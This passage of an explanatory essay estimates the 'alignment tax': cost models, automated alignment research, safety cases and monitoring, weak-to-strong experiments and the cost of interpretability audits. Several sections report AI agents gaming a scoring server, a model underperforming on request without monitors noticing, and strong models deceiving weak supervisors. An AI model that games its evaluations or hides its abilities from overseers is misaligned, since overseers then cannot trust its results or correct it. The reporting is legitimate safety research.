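of the development cost. A tax that would ruin a commercial product adds only about a tenth to the cost of the next model.

The result depends heavily on the 1% figure. If the untaxed work were worth 10% of the development cost, the same tax would bring the total to 110%. Leike adds that the performance tax on the next generation mustn't be much higher than on the current one, or the taxes would compound. The newly aligned model will presumably do the alignment work for its successor. If its tax were 10,000%, work worth 1% of the development cost would cost 101% of it.

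Leike also considers the case where a fixed amount of work would find a solution that works at any scale. The total cost, including the tax, then has to be less than Y, the most that humanity could raise before it's too late. If Y is $200 billion and the untaxed work costs $1 billion, a 10,000% tax brings the total to $101 billion, which is still affordable. If the untaxed work costs $150 billion, a 34% tax brings the total to $201 billion, which is too much. Leike thinks that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, and that reducing the tax mostly just saves money unless the untaxed cost is close to Y.

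Comparing X with Y assumes that such a solution exists and that money can buy it in time. If Yudkowsky is right that the field can't recognise good research, the money could produce nothing even if Y is far larger than X. Leike says that if alignment falls behind capabilities, people would have to slow or pause AI, which would be very difficult to coordinate. For automated alignment research, he therefore cares more about development cost and delay than about performance, and he wants the work to start as early as possible.

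### Safety tax functions

A technology's safety costs can be fixed, recurring, or a mix of the two. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt represents all three cases with a single curve. For a dangerous technology at capability level C, the curve gives the level of safety S needed to avert the danger. He measures C and S by the dollars or researcher-months spent to reach them, so the safety tax is the ratio S/C. A tax of 10% means spending ten cents on safety for every dollar spent on capability.

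In what he calls a once-and-done problem, S rises until someone finds a solution and then levels off. Fire-resistant materials, for example, protect much larger buildings than the ones people first used them for. In an ongoing problem, S keeps rising. Computer security is an example, because each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. Many problems have features of both. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals but permanently reduce efficiency a little, and although computer security is an ongoing problem, individual security holes often have clean fixes.

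Because S and C are running totals, the tax can be moderate overall even if safety was very expensive during one stretch of development. Suppose developers have spent $100 billion on capability and needed $5 billion for safety, a tax of 5%. The next $20 billion of capability then raises the safety requirement to $30 billion. The tax is now 30/120 = 25%, but developers had to spend $25 billion on safety to go with that last $20 billion of capability. Cotton-Barratt points out that after a large jump in capability, almost all additional work might have to go into safety for a while.

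He lists four features of the curve that determine how hard it is for developers to keep paying enough, in his guess at their order of importance:

- the height of the peak, since a tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to pay and a tax of 1,000 times capability spending would need very serious coordination
- how suddenly the tax rises to the peak
- how long the peak lasts, since people may accept a high cost more readily if it is a one-off
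- the long-run level, which matters because competition eventually has time to wear down any cost that developers can avoid

He expects most technologies to have a peak because early versions are too weak to need much safety work. Later, once nothing important is left to discover, people spend resources only on using the technology safely. In between, they also spend resources on research into how to do that. A technology could have several peaks, or none if the safety research finishes early enough.

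This picture has the same weakness as any estimate of F. Each curve is for one level of accepted risk, and if nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, the curves for different levels of risk lie far apart. A tax of 10% might then make an accident very unlikely or barely reduce the risk. Cotton-Barratt also acknowledges that his totals mix research costs with the cost of applying the results, so the curve depends on how much people do of each.

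### Why the peak may come in the middle

Cotton-Barratt (2024) argued in *AI safety tax dynamics* that the safety tax probably peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He considered only existential risks, so the tax could peak earlier for a company that also has to prevent smaller disasters.

He expects the tax to be low for AI that is about as good as people at research and strategy. Such a system would have trouble gaining enough power to rival governments and companies. It couldn't easily run its own leading AI lab either, because it would have to hide a huge amount of computing power. It might try to steer an existing lab in secret, but he thinks this would be much harder if labs were looking for it.

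The tax should fall again as AI approaches strong superintelligence. By then, moderately superintelligent systems will have worked out much of the general theory of supervising smarter systems. Researchers may also have found ways to build minds that think safely by design and need little oversight.

In the middle period, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and not at others. AI is probably easier to apply to capabilities research early on, because good measures of capability are easier to design than good measures of safety. The same amount of safety work could then take up a much larger share of the total effort. Suppose safety takes 10 units of effort for every 100 of capability. If AI cuts the effort needed for capability work to a tenth and for safety work to a half, safety takes 5 units for every 10 of capability, and the tax rises from 10% to 50%. If the reductions are reversed,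 safety takes 1 unit for every 50 of capability, and the tax falls to 2%.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the early part of this account reasonably well, because the agents did real damage but didn't take over anything lasting. The low early tax, however, depends on labs monitoring their own models. That monitoring is part of the safety Cotton-Barratt expected by default, but it costs money, and in July 2026 OpenAI wasn't monitoring every run in which models used tools.

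The fall after the peak is more doubtful because it depends on AI being good at questions whose answers nobody can easily check. Will Aldred, a commenter, put only a 30–40% chance on superintelligence being philosophically competent by default, meaning that it wouldn't cause a catastrophe through bad philosophy while trying to do what people wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that his own argument needs a weaker skill, reasoning well about questions that have factual answers people can't yet test. Researchers could select for this skill on toy problems whose answers they know, but that works only if it carries over to real problems. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in his picture.

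If he is right, today's models are on the low part of the curve, and a developer who budgets for superhuman AI based on current costs will set aside too little.

### Whether research labour is getting cheaper

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured how well AI can do one kind of alignment research. They gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

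Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each could see the others' results. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly reduced performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

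The top-scoring method for each problem also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, compared with up to $1,200 for a single human idea. These figures exclude the cost of the chips that trained the models.

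The comparison is biased towards the agents because the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. They also found that agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which is clearer evidence that proposing methods for such problems no longer needs much expert time.

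Some of the agents' research did not have to be repeated for each model, because their methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had practised on. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet's best attempt used about 2,400 training examples, while training for the open model Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 pairs of ranked answers.

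The overhead on a new model could therefore be very small for known problems. But the early version of Opus had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet had optimised against the same audit that produced the 65% figure. Chen and colleagues measured only the ten problems and caution that the result doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole.

Most of the remaining cost is in finding and measuring problems. Someone has to build the benchmarks and replace them when the tasks become too easy for models. An agent has nothing to optimise against when a failure is new or rare. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each test would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to rise if that happens.

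People also have to check the agents. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, usually because an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score. Errors in harder research are less obvious. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, warns that even without sabotage, AI could produce convincing research with critical errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model.

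The need for people to check results limits how much cheap labour can save. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 70% of a research budget pays for proposing and testing methods and 30% pays for people to check the results. If agents do the proposing and testing at $4 an hour instead of $150, the budget falls to 0.7 × 4/150 + 0.3 ≈ 32% of its old size. Making the agents free would save only another two percentage points.

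### Safety cases and monitoring

Some developers are adding checks that they must repeat for every model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in safety-critical industries have long written safety cases, but OpenAI described the full version as an aspiration for AI, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability and makes the argument harder to establish than in aviation or nuclear power.

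Anthropic has estimated that a full safety case for an AI system could run to hundreds of pages. OpenAI's guidelines ask for several kinds of work on each training run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers review the training data both by hand and with AI agents, and have partly trained versions of the new model attack the environment that contains it. A colleague outside the team writing the safety case then writes a dissent that looks for holes in its argument, and the training team has to answer it, 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The senior leaders who review the case can each veto the run. If a problem such as a newly discovered security hole undermines the argument, the company should be ready to pause every run that relied on it.

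The wages for this work are probably small beside the cost of a frontier model. If 40 people spent a month on a safety case at $40,000 each, the total would be $1.6 million, or 0.3% of a $500 million training run. The delay matters more. A two-week review adds about 8% to a six-month release cycle and 15% to a three-month one, so reviews would take up a larger share of the schedule if AI progress sped up. These figures are invented, and developers could shorten the delay by doing some of the work during earlier stages. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the requirements slow its releases.

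OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the compute needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute used by the monitored activity. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, and only suspicious cases go to AI investigators, which are slower and use more compute. This resembles the proposal in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* to reserve the most demanding safeguards for a few dangerous actions. If half of a developer's compute goes to activity it monitors, the monitoring adds 10% to the total. This overhead rises with the amount of work the models do, unlike the one Leike estimated for InstructGPT. The percentage could also rise if more behaviour looked suspicious.

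Monitoring isn't part of alignment under Christiano's narrow definition, but OpenAI says it relies heavily on containment during training because it can't yet rely on alignment to prevent harm. So the 20% is partly due to the lack of a better alignment method, and a one-time discovery could reduce it.

OpenAI has also had to replace safeguards it had already built. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. After the attack on Hugging Face, it also rebuilt much of the isolation around its research systems, which it said caused "great cost and delays". OpenAI can reuse much of this work, but the old tests and isolation also looked like one-time costs until a new kind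 of model made them inadequate.

In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and that the limits could change as safeguards improve. Developers would have to produce new evidence at every threshold, so much of the cost would recur. OpenAI wants the standards to cover the whole industry so that careful developers don't fall behind, partly because its own pause in September hurt it competitively.

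## What weak-to-strong experiments say about lost capability

Safety reviews and monitoring cost money and take time. Alignment could also leave a developer with a system that performs below its ability, because people can only train a model on judgements they can make. The developer would then have paid for ability it couldn't use.

### Small models in place of people

Nobody can measure that loss directly before superhuman AI exists, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a stand-in. They worked at OpenAI, and Leike was one of them. In their experiments, a small language model takes the place of the human supervisor and a much larger one takes the place of the superhuman AI. The procedure has three steps:

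1. Train the small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train the large model, called the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, which shows how well the large model can do with proper supervision.

Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalization when a student model does better than the supervisor that labelled its training data. The student could instead copy its supervisor's mistakes, but a large model has already learned much from pretraining, so the labels may only need to indicate which of its abilities the task requires. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked.

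They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score).

Suppose the small model scores 60, the student scores 75 and the strong ceiling is 80. The student recovered 15 of the 20 points between the small model and the ceiling, so the PGR is 75%. A PGR of 0% means the student did no better than the small model, and 100% means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones.

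### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language datasets, which they turned into yes-or-no questions about topics such as ethics and common sense. They also tested them on finding the best move in chess puzzles and on reward modelling for ChatGPT, which meant predicting which of two answers a person had preferred. Reward modelling is the closest of these to real alignment work, because RLHF depends on it.

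Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Most successful improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language questions | More than 20% even across very large gaps in size, and often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
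| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% across small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size helped, especially for the largest students |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences, added roughly 10–20 points |

The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its supervisor. During training, the student's target is a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no. Suppose the supervisor puts a 40% chance on "yes" and the student's answer rounds to "yes". Burns and colleagues gave the student's answer a weight of up to 75% for the largest models, which makes the target

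0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85.

The student therefore trains towards "yes" even though its supervisor leaned towards "no". The method did slightly worse than plain training when the student wasn't much larger than the supervisor. It also used the fact that half of the correct answers were "yes", which a developer wouldn't always know. OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), adds that the method didn't work on ChatGPT preference data.

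Training through intermediate sizes is a small version of Christiano's hand-over. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next. This method worked on chess, where plain training recovered less as the gap between the weak and strong models grew. It gave only small gains on the language questions and none on reward modelling.

Some of the loss came from training for too long. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling and 15 on the language questions. Combined with the extra training on conversations, it would have raised PGR on reward modelling to 30–40%. But finding that moment required correct answers,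 which nobody will have for superhuman work.

People might avoid giving wrong labels by supervising only the tasks they understand and hoping that the training carries over to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tested this by training models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models got better at somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse.

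Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its current form would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, but that researchers could make progress on the problem with today's models.

### Newer models and unfamiliar data

Later experiments tested whether students keep their gains on data that differs from their training examples, as a superhuman system's work often would. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that plain weak-to-strong training often left the strong model worse than its weak supervisors on such data. Combining several supervisors and learning to give more weight to the accurate ones beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data, but this method requires at least one reasonably accurate supervisor.

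*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in reward models. The researchers used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion, and did the same with a pair of Qwen3 models. They trained each student on one collection of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness, then tested it on other collections about the same quality. Students that did well on data like their training data often did poorly on the other collections. Penalising the student for moving too far from its pretrained internal representations improved the results. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student still scored below its weak supervisor on an unfamiliar collection.

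Agents learn from whole sequences of actions instead of single labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model learned from a weaker model's attempts at interactive tasks, including failed ones. The student recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of a model trained on expert examples. On the ScienceWorld benchmark, a student did better than the expert-trained model. The "strong ceiling" is therefore the best result of one way of training with good data, and a better method can exceed it.

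For reasoning models, the loss also seems to depend on what developers do before reinforcement learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) covers training with few examples, noisy rewards, and stand-in rewards that need no correct answers. Some models quickly reached the maximum training reward and mostly memorised the examples, while others kept improving for a long time on both the training reward and new problems. The best predictor of which happened was whether a model's written steps supported its answer before reinforcement learning began. Supervised training on worked reasoning was necessary for good results, so developers may have to do it first to avoid losing capability later.

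More weak labels won't necessarily solve the problem. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) presents a mathematical framework in which brief training on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answers, no matter how much data the developer has, because the errors are systematic and don't average out. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also attributes the main limits to the weak model's quality and the training objective.

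### Training without outside labels

Another way to avoid a supervisor's mistakes is to leave the supervisor out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that has a pretrained model label the training data itself. The algorithm searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict well from the rest. The researchers then train the model on these labels.

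Another experiment used a task at which models are much better than people, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. The algorithm reached 80%, matching training on correct labels, while a model prompted with the human labels fell well short. This is stronger evidence than most weak-to-strong results because the weak supervisors were real people. But the task is a simple choice between two options, and the correct answers were already available for checking.

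Wen and colleagues then used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. A developer who used the method could save most of the cost of human labels, but the assistant might lose some technical ability.

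The method works only for ideas the model has already formed. The researchers invented a user who liked any poem that mentioned the sun, and asked the model to label which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference. The resulting model did no better than chance. An operator's particular wishes may be more like this preference than like mathematical correctness. If so, the developer would still have to teach those wishes with outside labels, which brings back the problem of weak supervision.

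### AI agents as the researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better training methods. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a student with 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which chat answers people preferred. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

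One of the agents' methods, which reached 78%, estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example. It bases these estimates on how confident the supervisor was, how stable the strong model's own judgement was when the wording changed, and whether the two models agreed. It uses these estimates to correct the labels, trains the student on them, and then uses the student to correct them again.

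The 97% figure probably overstates how well the agents did. They could submit unlimited solutions to the server that scored them, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Some worked out the correct answer to a question by submitting each possible answer and seeing which one raised the score. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the tests in other ways, such as by running the code that the model was supposed to judge.

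The best method also reached a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, which was about twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied heavily on what the strong model could do without training, and the strong model was much weaker at coding.

None of this has yet been shown to help a production model. Wen and colleagues tried only one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, and gained half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as the one that had reached 78%. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting the model's preferences was too crude.

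If such methods have to be found again for every model, developers will have to pay for the search each time. The $18,000 spent on this project would be trivial for a frontier developer, but its models were so small that each training run took less than two hours. The same search on a frontier model would cost far more.

### Why recovering 80% isn't a 20% tax

Subtracting the PGR from 100% doesn't give the alignment tax, because the PGR depends on how bad the supervisor is, and the supervisor isn't part of the finished product. In the example above, the student scored 75 and the ceiling was 80, so the finished model falls five points short of what it could do. The PGR was 75% with a supervisor that scored 60. With the same student and ceiling scores, it would have been 87.5% if the supervisor had scored 40 and 50% if the supervisor had scored 70.

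The PGR also becomes meaningless when the supervisor is almost as good as the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 70.0, the ceiling is 70.1 and the student scores 71.5, the PGR is 1,500%. Le and colleagues report PGRs of 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%, probably because the gaps were similarly tiny.

A better measure is to find the smaller model that would do equally well with proper supervision, then calculate how much less compute it needs. OpenAI did the first step. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model with the confidence loss typically performed "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5" on the language questions, despite recovering nearly 80% of the performance gap. A developer in this position would have paid for GPT-4 and got the performance of an earlier generation. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training compute, so nobody outside the company can calculate the exact difference in compute.

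An image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues allows a fuller calculation. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early neural network, and the students were classifiers built on two newer networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8.

| Network | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.6% | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 41.5% |

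ViT-B/8 trained on AlexNet's labels was about as accurate as ResNet-50 trained on correct labels. By the usual counts, which Burns and colleagues don't give, ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiplications for each image and ViT-B/8 about 78 billion. With the poorer labels, the developer therefore used roughly 19 times as much compute to run a model of the same accuracy. In Leike's unit that is a tax of about 1,800%, whereas subtracting the PGR from 100% would suggest 58.5%. The two networks have different designs, so some of the difference in compute is unrelated to size.

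For models of the same design, a simple assumption gives a general rule. Suppose the score of a properly supervised model rises by the same amount each time its training compute grows tenfold. Let G be the strong model's compute divided by the weak model's. A student with a PGR of r then performs like a properly supervised model with Gʳ times the weak model's compute. Its developer used G times as much, so the compute is larger than necessary by a factor of

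G / Gʳ = G¹⁻ʳ.

Burns and colleagues suggest that an alignment plan might have to bridge a roughly 10,000-fold gap in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. With a gap that large, a PGR of 80% means using 10,000^0.2 ≈ 6.3 times as much compute as necessary.

| PGR | Gap of 100 times | Gap of 10,000 times | Gap of 10 million times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
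| 20% | 40 | 1,600 | 400,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 97% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

These factors are for training compute. The compute needed to run a model usually grows more slowly, because developers also train larger models on more data. If parameters and data grow by the same factor, running compute grows by the square root of the training factor, so 6.3 becomes 2.5, or a tax of 150%. Real scores also don't rise in a perfectly straight line. If progress slows near the ceiling, the last few points represent less capability than they appear to, but regaining them by scaling up takes more compute.

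The conversion still overstates the alignment tax if a corner-cutting developer also has to train on human ratings. If a careful developer uses 6.3 times the necessary compute and a corner-cutting one uses twice the necessary compute, the careful one uses about 3.2 times as much as the other, a tax of roughly 220%. If both train in the same way, the tax from this source is zero.

The careless developer could instead reward an agent for measurable results, such as profits, without requiring anyone to understand how the agent achieved them. That could draw out abilities that human judgement misses, but it could also teach the agent to deceive customers. If this recovered the lost capability, the careful developer's disadvantage would be the whole shortfall. Better weak-to-strong methods would reduce that disadvantage, although the rival could also use them to make its own products more capable.

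### How people differ from small models

A small model's mistakes may be easier to overcome than a person's. Larger students in the 2023 experiments copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, which suggests that large models are bad at imitating small ones. Future models will probably be very good at imitating people, because they learn from human text. A student might then learn to predict what its human supervisor would say instead of what is true.

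Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the student could easily copy its supervisor, because every question included the supervisor's opinion. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. They also compared two sets of labels with the same error rate. The student did much better than its labels when the mistakes were random, but hardly better than its supervisor when it could predict them. A supervisor's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much capability a student will lose. People make predictable mistakes, such as trusting a confident tone, so weak-to-strong results obtained with small models are probably too optimistic. Burns and colleagues suggested checking the comparison between small models and human supervisors by having third-grade children supervise strong models.

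### What the student may have read already

Pretraining may also have made the students' tasks unusually easy, because the pretraining text probably included questions similar to those in the language tests, along with people's answers. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains the effect as drawing out knowledge that the strong model already has. That explanation covers fewer cases as models become superhuman, because no one has written down superhuman answers for them to read. A model would have to acquire superhuman skills in some other way, such as trial and error, and those skills might be harder to bring out with flawed labels.

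The image experiment is somewhat reassuring, because ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8 both beat AlexNet without having seen any labelled images in pretraining. But the students recovered only 42–58% of the gap. People also recognise objects easily, so the experiment can't show whether labels from confused supervisors would bring out an ability that people don't have.

### A student that resists

As far as anyone could tell, every student model in these experiments was trying to fit the labels it received. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that base models won't have long-term goals or deceive their developers, but a superhuman model might do both.

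*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) describes an early test of this worry. The researchers gave strong models goals that could conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless, and checked whether the models did worse on one to earn more reward on the other. They counted this as deception if the mistakes fell in areas that the strong model knew and the weak supervisor didn't. They found such deception, and it became more common as the gap in ability between the two models grew. A conflict built into the rewards isn't the same as a secret aim, but the trend is discouraging because the gap between people and AI will keep growing.

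Resistance could also distort the measurement. A model that deliberately did badly when its developers trained it on correct answers would lower the strong ceiling and inflate the PGR. OpenAI's testers found that Astra could underperform on request without its monitors noticing. With superhuman models, developers would have no answer key of their own to show them that the ceiling was too low.

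## What it costs to inspect a frontier model's internals

A model that resists its training may still give every answer its developer wants, so answers alone can't reveal its aims. In an interpretability audit, researchers search the model's internal computation for hidden goals and dangerous behaviour. A developer cutting corners would skip the audit, so the audit's whole cost counts towards the alignment tax.

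An audit built on the best-known method has four steps:

1. Researchers run the model on billions of tokens of text and record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.
2. They train a second, much simpler network to split those numbers into features, which are patterns that ideally each stand for one concept.
3. People or AI models read the passages where a feature is most active and write a label for it, such as "errors in code".
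4. Investigators use the labelled features, along with ordinary conversations, to search for goals that the developer didn't intend.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A model's activations at one point in a text are a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely means much by itself. Many researchers think a model represents a concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of all the numbers. The list can represent more concepts than it has numbers because only a few concepts matter at any moment.

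A sparse autoencoder is the second network, and it tries to recover those directions. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each of length one, and rebuilds an activation x as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant and fᵢ, which is never negative, is how active feature i is. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets how strongly. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation perfectly with the first two directions at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ, or with the third alone at strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single feature.

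Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, were the first at Anthropic to apply this method to a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They found millions of features, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, security holes in code, and treacherous turns. They could also change the model's behaviour by setting a feature to a high value. When they asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it can't do, it said it had. After they turned up a feature for internal conflict, it revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. They warned against reading too much into such features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

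### Published costs

Templeton and colleagues inspected only one layer in the middle of Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features, but about 65% of them were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, describes a dictionary of 16 million features trained on one layer of GPT-4. Better training methods left only 7% of its features dead, so it had about 15 million working features, compared with about 12 million in Anthropic's larger dictionary.

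Google DeepMind was the first of the three to cover whole models, although much smaller ones. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's open Gemma 2 models, at three places in each layer. This took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) put it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two models it covered completely. Auditing that model alone would have taken less compute, because the total also includes a smaller model and several versions of each autoencoder, more than 2,000 in all.

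*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this took about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as before, and that the autoencoders had over a trillion parameters in total.

| Researchers | Model inspected | Coverage | Largest dictionary | Resources reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
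| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | One middle layer | 34 million features | – |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | One late layer | 16 million features | 40 billion tokens of text |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters | Every layer | 1 million features | About 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute; 20 pebibytes stored |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Every layer | 1 million features | About 110 petabytes stored |

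A newer release, Qwen Scope (2026), also covers open models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests six Qwen Scope autoencoders, each with 65,536 features, on a model with 8 billion parameters. The public evidence on whole-model inspection therefore comes from models far smaller than those at the frontier.

### An estimate for one large model

Suppose a developer wants to inspect a model with a trillion parameters, 100 layers and activations 15,000 numbers long, which it trained on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, or 1.8 × 10²⁶ in total. Assuming a chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the training run costs $250 million.

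For the autoencoder, take Gao and colleagues' 16 million features and 40 billion tokens. It has one parameter for every pairing of a feature with an activation number, in both its encoder and its decoder, so it has

2 × 15,000 × 16 million = 4.8 × 10¹¹ parameters.

Training it takes about 1.2 × 10²³ calculations, at six per parameter per token, and costs $160,000. Recording the activations means running the large model on the same text, at about two calculations per parameter per token. That adds $110,000, but one run supplies the activations for every layer.

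Labels are harder to price. We assume that an AI model can label a feature for one cent, and that ten people spend a month on the investigation at $40,000 each.

| Step | One place in one layer | Three places in all 100 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording activations | $0.11 million | $0.11 million |
| Training autoencoders | $0.16 million | $48 million |
| Labelling every feature | $0.16 million | $48 million |
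| Investigators | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Total | $0.83 million | About $97 million |
| Share of the training run's cost | 0.3% | 39% |

The estimate doesn't include storage. At four bytes per number, the precision Lieberum and colleagues used, the activations would take up 2.4 petabytes for one place and 720 petabytes for all 300. They found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them, but a developer that couldn't store 720 petabytes would have to process the layers in batches and pay for several runs.

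Labelling could cost far less, because investigators don't need a label for every feature. Templeton and colleagues found the features relevant to a particular question with one or a few well-chosen prompts. Without the labels, full coverage comes to about 19% of the training cost. Google DeepMind reported a similar share for Gemma Scope, though it used smaller autoencoders and trained several versions of each.

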